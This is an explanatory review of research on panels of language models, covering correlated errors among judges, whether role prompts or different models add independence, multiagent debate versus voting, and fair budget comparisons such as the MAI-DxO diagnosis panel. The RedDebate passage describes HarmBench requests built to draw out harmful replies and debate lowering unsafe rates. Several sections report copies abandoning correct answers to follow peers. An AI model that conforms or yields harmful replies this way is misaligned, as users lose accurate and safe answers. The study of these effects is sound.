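Some of this correlation might come from the tests instead of the models. Suppose two models answer all 1,000 questions on a test correctly, but the answer key contains 20 mistakes. Each model scores 98 percent, and their recorded errors have a correlation of 1, although neither model made a real error. This could also help explain why the most accurate models seem to agree most. When a model makes fewer real errors, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of its recorded errors.

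Some test questions are faulty. Of the ten questions on Colombian law that models most often got wrong, two asked about a document that the models never received, one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one was ambiguous. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models, so faulty questions can't account for most of the models' shared errors.

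Ambiguity could matter more in Kohli's test, because a third of the sentence pairs came from those people disagreed on most. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each pair, and these counted as only 5.8 votes. The labels were independent given the pair, as separate replies from one model are, so the whole drop from ten to 5.8 came from differences between the pairs.

Kohli tested in two ways whether disagreement among people explains the overlap in the judges' errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 votes, compared with 2.18 across all pairs. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, which kept any correlation due to that disagreement and removed the rest. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Disagreement among people therefore explains only a small part of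 the overlap, although a pair can be easy for people and still be hard for every model.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. An ordinary key has only one correct label, so if 60, 30 and 10 percent of people choose three different labels, it treats the second and third as equally wrong. On three tasks, the 32 judges came as close to the human shares as about 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. With an ordinary key, the same judges counted as between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. The choice of key and measure can change the result by a factor of two or three, but all of these results are far below 32.

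Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept the same pair have made the same mistake.

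The researchers tested 15 open models this way and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent was false, but they miss cases where both models consistently choose the false claim. The researchers needed labels to find those cases, but labeling errors don't seem to be the main cause of the shared errors. The correlation between models' answers was 0.28 on a dataset of simple statements with almost no labeling errors, and 0.24 on the dataset with the most.

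### A new role or a new model

A role prompt changes the context, so it can change the model's chance of success on each question. Two roles make fewer of the same mistakes if one tends to succeed where the other fails. But a low correlation between their errors isn't valuable by itself. If one code reviewer approves everything and another rejects everything, they never make the same mistake and their errors have a correlation of −1, but neither reviewer's verdicts depend on the code.

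The Amazon study most directly compares changing the prompt with changing the model. A single judge was right 88.0 percent of the time on average. A vote among three prompts on one model raised this to 89.9 percent, and a vote among three models with the same prompt to 91.8 percent. The prompts did have some effect, since Scarinci and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated calls with one prompt would probably have had a correlation much higher than 0.53. But only one of their three prompts assigned a role. The others gave direct instructions or worked examples, so the experiment tests prompt changes in general.

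Kohli also reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. This shows that a different wording doesn't make different models fail on different questions. All nine judges received the same new version each time, so the result doesn't show what would happen if each judge had its own role.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles and had them judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, while the skeptic's correlations with the other two were 0.52 and 0.65. By the formula, the three roles count as about 1.3 votes. The copies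 read each other's arguments before giving their final verdicts, which may have made the verdicts more alike (the next section covers debate).

Ji used an automatic method to rewrite the three role prompts. One new version of the skeptic's prompt raised accuracy by about five points in two comparisons, although the first gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tried. The panel got 49 of the 120 test items wrong with every version of the prompts.

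The skeptic's lower correlations suggest that the content of a role matters. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) supports this. When models judged how similar stories were, error correlation was 19 percent lower for more distinctly written characters than for characters described as ordinary readers. A vote across characters and models also beat the best individual judge. A panel of "expert one", "expert two" and "expert three" would probably gain less than one whose members have to look for different faults.

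Changing the model usually lowers the correlation further, but the practical benefit also depends on how accurate the new model is. Gorbett and colleagues split the probability that two judges both accept a false claim into two parts. If e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates on such claims, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Two reviewers will sometimes miss the same bug even if their errors are unrelated, and correlation between their errors makes this more common. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of bugs. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 4 percent. With the Amazon study's correlation of 0.53 for two prompts on one model, that rises to 12.5 percent, and with its correlation of 0.34 for two different models, it rises to 9.4 percent. But if the second reviewer missed only 10 percent of bugs, the figure would be 8.4 percent even with a correlation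 of 0.53. A developer who replaces a reviewer with a weaker model for variety could therefore let more bugs through.

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But both models' probes accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9 percent of the time) as within them (9.8 percent). With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9 percent) than within them (8.4 percent). The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

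Such tests can favor a model that looks weaker on its own. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. In all eight cases, the new panel made more varied errors and was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but tended to make the same mistakes as the other members. However, the gains were small, and finding these replacements required an answer key.

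A simple vote can waste the variety in a panel that mixes copies of one model with other models. If five of seven agents run on the same model, those five can decide every vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family with nearly identical errors contributes about one effective vote but still gets a vote for each member. Giving each family one vote can correct this, provided every family is right more often than not.

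## Whether debate between copies adds anything

When a panel only votes, its members can't learn from one another. If one of five copies notices an error that the other four missed, it loses the vote. Debate lets the copies read each other's reasoning first, so the one copy could persuade the rest. But four mistaken copies could also talk the fifth out of a correct answer.

### How a debate runs

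Most later studies use a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Suppose three copies of a model work on a school mathematics problem:

1. The program sends the problem to each copy in a separate call. Two copies answer 40 and one answers 44.
2. The program adds the other copies' answers and reasoning to each copy's context and asks for an updated answer.
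3. Each copy keeps or changes its answer. If the copy that answered 44 had noticed a discount that the others overlooked, they may now switch to 44.
4. The program can repeat the exchange. At the end, it takes the most common answer.

With three copies and two exchanges, the model writes nine answers. The debaters have little independence in the sense used earlier, because they share weights, wait for each round to finish, and have read the others' answers after the first exchange.

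A debate could beat a single answer because it produces more samples, because the debaters exchange arguments, or because the debaters differ. Du and colleagues reported that debate did better than single-model methods on six tasks, but a comparison with one answer can't separate these causes. A vote among nine separate answers has the extra samples without the exchange. Copies that revise their own answers alone can reconsider the problem without seeing the other copies' answers. For a debate among different models, the matching comparison is a vote among separate answers from those models.

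In the first of these comparisons, debate scored lower than self-consistency with the same number of answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the debate procedure with three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. Debate scored 83.2 percent after one exchange, when the copies had written six answers in total, and 83.0 percent after two, when they had written nine. Self-consistency scored 85.3 percent with six answers and 88.2 percent with nine. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five versions of debate on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent methods.

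### Nine separate answers instead of a debate

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the same comparison on 23 open models. They chose fairly small models because a stronger one would solve nearly every problem alone, leaving little for debate to improve. In the debate, three copies of a model answered separately in the first round and then debated for two more. The alternative was a vote among nine separate answers. The table shows average accuracy on 100 problems per task.

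| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It tied with nine separate answers on three tasks and did worse on CommonsenseQA. The debaters wrote about as many tokens as the separate copies, but they also read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

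A technical fault at first made debate look worse than this. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the transcript filled their context, so they returned empty answers in later rounds, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues corrected the problem and by less than 0.1 afterward. Other negative results could contain the same fault if nobody checked for empty answers.

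When most of a team was wrong in the first round, teams of different models corrected the majority 63.7 percent of the time, and teams of copies of one model did so 42.9 percent of the time. But across 80 mixed teams, debate scored 88.4 percent, while a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models scored 89.4 percent. Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons.

These findings are compatible. The overturned majorities include only questions the team initially got wrong, but debate can also lead agents to abandon correct answers. Agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent. Extra samples can also overturn a wrong majority, because a wrong answer given by two of three samples may be in the minority among nine. A developer with several small models would therefore benefit from using them all, but Ferreira and colleagues' results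 suggest that the debate itself is unnecessary.

### Copies that revise alone

Comparing debate with nine separate answers can't show whether the exchange matters more than the revision, because copies that answer separately don't revise their work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with ten copies of each of three models. In one arrangement, the copies debated for three rounds, and each read the other nine copies' answers. In another, each copy saw only its own previous answer and received the same request to revise it. In a third, each copy saw other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three, the program took the most common final answer.

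GSM-Hard consists of school math problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult exam questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table's GSM-Hard row for Qwen covers 1,017 problems, and each of the other rows covers 100.

| Task and model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens per problem: debate | Tokens per problem: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
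| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

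Copies that revised alone scored higher in every row, although Llama's differences were not statistically significant. They also used only about 30 to 45 percent as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did best when it read about unrelated problems, so the other copies' work on the actual problem gave it no measurable help. (The unrelated solutions may have helped with arithmetic or formatting.)

The immediate cause of Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard was that copies abandoned correct answers 70 percent of the time after reading the others' responses. At the end, at least one copy still had the right answer on 53.0 percent of the problems, but the vote picked it on only 20.7 percent.

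The experiment put debate at a disadvantage by limiting the length of arguments. The program cut each copy's reasoning to 140 tokens before showing it to the others, and on GSM-Hard the copies could write only 350 tokens per turn. A correct argument that needed more space would have been cut off. The results are strong evidence against having copies of a small model trade short summaries, but weaker evidence against debate with full arguments.

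### Why voting might do most of the work

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for such results. In its model, an agent has a positive number αₖ for each possible answer k, representing its belief in that answer. The agent gives answer k with probability αₖ divided by the sum of its α values. After each round, it increases each αₖ by the number of agents, including itself, that gave answer k.

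Suppose five copies each start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the only wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If c of the five answer correctly, every copy's new probability is

p = (3 + c) / 10.

With four correct answers, p rises to 0.7, and with two it falls to 0.5. On average three copies are right, so the average value of p is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Debate can move a team toward the right answer or away from it, but it doesn't make the average agent more accurate.

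Voting does help in this model. Each copy is right 60 percent of the time, and a vote among the five first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one exchange, a new vote is right only 66.7 percent of the time, because all five copies have updated on the same five answers and an unlucky first round misleads them all. The two rounds produce ten answers in total, while a vote among just nine separate answers would be right 73.3 percent of the time.

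The central assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a carefully derived answer has the same influence as a lucky guess. The proof therefore shows what follows if arguments add no extra information, but not that real arguments add none. The model also assumes that each copy's most likely answer is the right one, which isn't true of the hard questions in the earlier voting example.

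In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, agents switched from wrong answers to right ones almost twice as often as the reverse, whereas a martingale model would predict no average gain in accuracy. This doesn't prove that the agents followed good arguments, because agents that always joined the majority would also become more accurate wherever majorities are usually right, and the team's vote would stay the same.

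Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven tests and found that a vote among the copies' first answers scored higher on average than debate, although debate used more computation. For Qwen, a single answer averaged 72.1 percent, the best of nine debate settings 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. For Llama, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 percent and no debate setting scored more than 84. Without that test, Qwen's best debate setting and the vote are about level, at 73.4 and 73.2 percent, while voting still leads by about two points for Llama.

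The theory also suggests that giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones would improve debate. Choi and colleagues tried several changes meant to preserve correct answers from one round to the next, and these worked better than ordinary debate.

### Two studies in debate's favor

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for debate. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, another collection of exam questions. The model scored 64.3 percent when it answered each question once. With up to about 20 times as much computation, it scored 68.7 percent with the best self-consistency setting and 70.0 percent with the best debate setting.

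A third method, mixture-of-agents, scored 71.4 percent. Several "proposers" answer the question, and each proposer in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a combined one. After the last layer of proposers, an aggregator writes the final answer. Despite the method's name, every proposer and the aggregator ran on the same model, so its 2.7-point lead over self-consistency came from how the copies combined their answers. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced some proposers with a different model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

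The leads are small. Debate's 1.3-point lead corresponds to 13 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Debate and mixture-of-agents also have two settings, the number of agents and the number of rounds or layers, while self-consistency has only one. Comparing each method's best result therefore gives the first two more opportunities to score high by chance. However, self-consistency stopped improving at about ten answers, so sampling more would probably not have eliminated the leads.

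*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used debate to make models' responses safer. Three different small models answered requests designed to draw out harmful responses, then read and criticized each other's replies. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, 38.7 percent of the models' single responses were unsafe. The figure fell to 32.9 percent when each model revised its own responses without help, and to 28.8 percent when the three debated. Adding a "Socratic" agent that asked the debaters for evidence and clarification lowered it to 21.0 percent. The order was the same for a second group of three models, with 37.0 percent for revising alone, 34.7 percent for debate and 28.9 percent for debate with the Socratic agent.

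The paper also compares debate with self-critique, in which a model revises its responses according to safety rules written by people. Self-critique remained less safe even with extra rounds to match debate's output tokens. But the debaters in this comparison had a memory of lessons from earlier unsafe responses. LlamaGuard, the program that flagged those responses, also graded the final results, so the debaters had already learned from its judgments. Without memory, the Socratic debate did worse than self-critique on HarmBench (21.0 versus 15.4 percent unsafe) and better on CoSafe, a set of conversations with less direct requests (4.5 versus 8.1 percent). Because the memory and the rules both complicate this comparison, the improvement over models that revised alone is cleaner evidence that exchange helps.

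### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main comparisons. A positive number means that debate did better.

| Study | Debaters | Alternative | What was equal | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Self-consistency | Answers written (nine) | −5.2 points |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 copies of a 7B or 8B model | Vote among the first answers | Number of agents; debate used more computation | −3.1 and −2.5 points |
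| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 copies, 23 models tested | Self-consistency | Answers written | −0.4 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 different models | Vote among the same models | Answers written | −1.0 points |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 10 copies of a 7B or 8B model | Copies revising alone | Agents and rounds | −1.7 to −27.6 points |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 4 copies of Llama 3.1 70B | Self-consistency | Estimated running time, roughly | +1.3 points |
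| Asad and colleagues | 3 different models | Models revising alone | Rounds | +4.1 and +2.3 points (fewer unsafe responses) |

How researchers count the budget matters because debate involves so much reading. Wunderlich and colleagues used estimated running time, and in their formulas writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one, so reading each other's answers adds little to the debaters' estimated time. A developer who pays for every token would find debate more expensive than this comparison suggests.

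The value of debate also depends on the task. Separate copies can vote on a question with one correct answer. Voting doesn't work for long replies to a dangerous request, but in a debate one valid objection may be enough to make a model withdraw a harmful reply. Asad and colleagues compared debate with taking five separate responses from each model. On average, 42.7 percent of those responses were unsafe, and on 29.7 percent of requests all five were. The unsafe rate for Socratic debate was 28.9 percent, slightly lower than even the 29.7 percent that would remain if someone picked a safe response whenever there was one. But the debaters were different models, and the questioner was GPT-4o mini, so this result doesn't show that copies of one model would benefit as much.

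Harder questions may also give debate more to do. Voting can't rescue a question on which most copies give the same wrong answer, but a good argument might. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared three separate votes with a debate between two copies and a moderator, using small Llama and Ministral models. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, Llama's debate was right and its vote wrong in 47 cases. In 17 of these, all three votes had agreed on the wrong answer. (The paper's summary says 66 percent, but its counts give that figure only if split votes are included.)

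Debate also got 37 questions wrong that Llama's vote had answered correctly, so the net gain was 3.4 points. On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7 percent with debate and 83.3 percent with voting. With Ministral, voting was slightly better on the questions that combine facts, and a single answer was best on GSM8K. Every method had the same limit of 960 output tokens, but debate used several times as many tokens as voting on the fact-combining questions.

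Hu and colleagues found that debate was safest when all three votes differed. In those 74 cases, debate between Llama copies scored 35 percent and voting scored 16 percent. When the votes split two to one, debate did worse than voting did, for both models. A developer could have the copies vote first and debate only when all three votes differ, although the improvement was small and not statistically significant. This rule would also miss mistakes that all the copies confidently share.

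### Conformity, and disagreement on request

Agreement at the end of a debate doesn't show that the members checked each other's work. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, Qwen's copies reached 90.1 percent agreement on MMLU-Hard after debating and 81.7 percent after revising alone, but the debating team was less accurate. On GSM-Hard, reading just two peers was enough for Qwen to adopt the most common answer 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent after reading nine. The majority may be right, but agreement that comes from imitation adds no evidence beyond the first vote.

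More recent models seem to hold their positions more firmly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models discuss 50 opinion questions on social and political issues. Some debates used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and others mixed it with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. For each reply, the model received an instruction to be friendly, an instruction to be hostile, or no instruction about tone.

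Without a hostile instruction, two copies of Terra reported strong agreement with each other in 87.3 percent of replies. With a hostile instruction, strong agreement fell to 16.7 percent, but most replies reported mild agreement and only 12.0 percent reported disagreement. In mixed pairs, hostile instructions produced disagreement in 43.7 percent of replies. A separate model judged the replies without seeing the reported levels of agreement, and its judgments mostly matched them.

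The members rarely changed their own answers. In every arrangement, between 92.2 and 96.6 percent of final choices matched the initial ones. In one exchange, both Terra and Inkling rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, and Inkling accepted the corrections without changing its choice. Such an exchange can improve an explanation even when the conclusion stays the same.

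The questions have no correct answer, so Qian's results don't show whether the models were right to keep their answers, and models that already agree have little reason to switch. But the results do show that an instruction can change how much disagreement appears in a transcript while barely changing the answers. A heated exchange between a "critic" and an "author" is therefore weak evidence that the two reached different judgments.

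### Whether personas help

Giving each copy a persona is an easy way to try to create real differences between them. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they chose the combinations whose descriptions differed most in the model's internal representation. These teams were generally less accurate than copies without personas, and their accuracy fell significantly, by 2.1 to 4.4 points, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

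Teams of three nearly identical personas did even worse, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, so variety was not the cause. Playing any character seems to have lowered these small models' accuracy, and differences between the characters recovered part of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so it may not occur in current leading ones.

Giving an agent a useful task may work better than giving it a personality. In Asad and colleagues' experiments, the Socratic questioner lowered the rate of unsafe responses in both groups of models. A pair of agents, one that always attacked a response and one that always supported it, had mixed results on HarmBench. Compared with ordinary debate, the pair lowered the unsafe rate from 28.8 to 24.9 percent in one group but raised it from 34.7 to 36.4 percent in the other. The questioner had to find a gap in each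 response, while the attacker objected whether or not the response was safe.

Giving a single model several roles looks more promising in medical diagnosis. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had a model invent five specialists suited to each of 570 cases. The specialists wrote separate lists of possible diagnoses, challenged one another's suggestions and ranked the results. This improved recall, the share of the reference diagnoses that the final list included, by 4 to 12 points for every model tested except the smallest, which lost 3.7.

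Coburn and colleagues tested whether the steps alone were responsible by sending a single specialist through the whole process with Qwen-2.5-32B. Compared with one ordinary answer, recall fell by 5.44 points and precision rose by 10.74. With no other specialists to suggest diagnoses, the agent mostly used the extra rounds to remove its own. A majority vote over 35 separate answers, the same number of calls that five specialists make over seven rounds, also had lower recall than the five specialists.

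This is good evidence that several personas can widen a search, but it doesn't show that they need to debate. Five specialists list more possibilities than one, and a majority vote removes diagnoses that only a few answers mention. A fairer test would merge the lists of five specialists who never spoke to each other. Only 11 percent of the correct diagnoses the specialists found entered the consensus during the round of challenges.

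On average, that share rose to 35 percent in the 89 cases where a single answer had found no correct diagnosis. The specialists found at least one in 48 of them. But the researchers selected these cases because the first attempt had failed, so a second attempt by the same agent would probably also have found a correct diagnosis in some. Longer lists can also reduce precision. In the quarter of cases that were easiest for a single agent, the specialists' precision was 8.3 points lower, which in a hospital could mean more unnecessary tests.

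## Comparing many agents with one on equal terms

The debate studies disagreed partly because the researchers held different things equal. Any comparison between a team and a single agent has the same problem, because adding agents rarely changes only the number of agents. A team usually generates more tokens and makes more attempts. Its role prompts contain advice that the single agent never receives, and its members may have better tools. Any of these differences could explain why a team scores higher.

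### What a team gets besides more agents

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) lists six resources that researchers should record for both systems: thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), total tokens, money, running time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools such as search engines or test programs. No experiment can hold all six equal. Five agents working in parallel can use five times as many tokens as one agent in about the same time, so two systems with equal running times can have very different token counts.

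A fair comparison doesn't always require exactly equal resources. Under the rule in *PACE*, a win counts only if the winner used no more of the compared resources than the loser. If a team uses more and wins, we can't tell whether teamwork or the extra resources made the difference. If a single agent uses less and wins or ties, the team did no better despite having more resources.

Many reported gains fail this test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, looking at cases where researchers had compared a team with both a single answer and several sampled answers from one agent. The team beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the sampled answers. Nine studies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field.

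Even "the same budget" can be ambiguous. As in the debate studies, matching the number of answers leaves out the tokens that debaters spend on reading. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the messages from the previous round, the number of separate answers that would use the same total tokens is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in an ordinary call. When replies are as long as prompts, r is 0.5, and the fair match for three agents that debate for three rounds is 15 separate answers, not nine.

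Some differences between systems don't show up in counts of tokens or other resources. An instruction to look for evidence against the first guess takes about a dozen tokens but could matter more than thousands of tokens of reasoning. Tools can matter too, since a "tester" that can run code has an advantage over a single agent that can't. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) removes the difference in tools by giving the same tools, scoring and token accounting to six multi-agent workflows, including CAMEL, and one single-agent controller.

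### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO, a medical system from Microsoft AI, combines several of these problems. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The agent starts with a few sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the program totals the price of the tests and a $300 charge for each visit.

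In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
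- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3 model.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel that tracks its spending | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| One panel without a spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

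The single panel's 3.3-point gain in accuracy, about ten cases, was not statistically significant. Its reduction in cost and the gain in accuracy from running several panels were both significant. A single panel did improve accuracy significantly with most other models, which had started from lower scores.

The minimal prompt told the single agent how to format its requests and to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but it did not mention cost. The panel had a member whose whole job was to avoid waste. The fall from $7,850 to $4,735 therefore shows that o3 can diagnose these cases with much cheaper tests, but not that it needs five characters to do so.

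In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The single agent suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis with raising the possibility. But a single agent could also follow advice to consider possible exposures and ask questions before ordering tests.

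The missing control is a single agent with the panel's instructions and about the same number of reasoning tokens. Its prompt would tell it to rank three diagnoses, choose tests that distinguish between them, look for contrary evidence and prefer the cheaper of two equivalent tests, without assigning these jobs to characters. If the single agent matched the panel, the instructions would explain the gain. If it did worse, the exchange between the characters probably contributed something. The control for the several panels would be an equal number of separate runs with this prompt, followed by the same kind of final choice, because extra attempts often help a single agent too.

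Nori and colleagues also prepared the two systems unequally. They developed the panel with physicians' help and deliberately kept the single agent's prompt simple. However, they kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until the design was final, and the panel still did better on those, so its advantage did not come only from tuning to familiar cases. The comparison with human doctors is also unequal, because the 21 generalists, who averaged 20 percent, were not allowed to use search engines or other online sources and might normally have referred such patients to specialists.

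These objections don't make MAI-DxO a poor product. Running the model costs about $0.15 per case, very little compared with the price of the tests, so a hospital would have little reason to insist on a comparison with equal tokens. It could prefer the panel without knowing why it works. But a researcher who wants to know whether role-playing improves diagnosis needs the missing control.

### An argument that one agent should win

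*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect no advantage from a team. The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe.

Let Y be the correct answer and C everything a single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning. In a team, the next agent sees a message M that someone produced from C. Since M depends on Y only through C,

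I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a log file shows which of four equally likely servers has failed. The file carries two bits of information about the answer. If an agent passes on only that the fault is in one of the first two servers, its message carries one bit. The best guess from the message is right half the time, and the best guess from the file is always right.

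Tran and Kiela extend this from information to errors. Given any rule for guessing the answer from M, a single agent with access to C could write M itself and apply the same rule, so it would make the same errors. It might also have a better rule. The lowest possible error rate from C is therefore never higher than the lowest possible from M.

The theorem compares ideal predictors, which extract everything from what they see. It does not include a token budget, although Tran and Kiela use it to support a claim about equal budgets. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a message that states the factors adds no information in this technical sense. A reader who struggles with division would still find it useful. Real models are like that reader, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that they can improve through extra computation on a fixed text. Having agents talk to each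 other is one way to use that computation, and the theorem does not establish whether it is better or worse than the others.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge a related limit of their result, which assumes that the model uses its context perfectly. If a model overlooks facts in a long or confusing text, a good summary may give it more usable information than the original. Under the theorem, the summary can't contain more information than C, but it can contain more than the model uses from C.

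The argument also requires every message to come from C. When one agent looks up a web page or runs a test, its message can include facts that were not in the single agent's context. The inequality would apply again if a single agent with the same tools looked up the same page, but nothing guarantees that it would. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a similar theorem by Ao and colleagues that makes this condition explicit. Under that theorem, a central decision-maker does at least as well as a team if no new outside signals arrive.

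### Five teams with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. One agent received the whole thinking budget in a single call, while each team divided it among its members. There were five designs:

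- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and another call combines the results.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner creates separate subtasks, and workers solve them without waiting for each other.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two debaters answer and criticize each other, and a judge picks the better answer.
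- Ensemble: several workers answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
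| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

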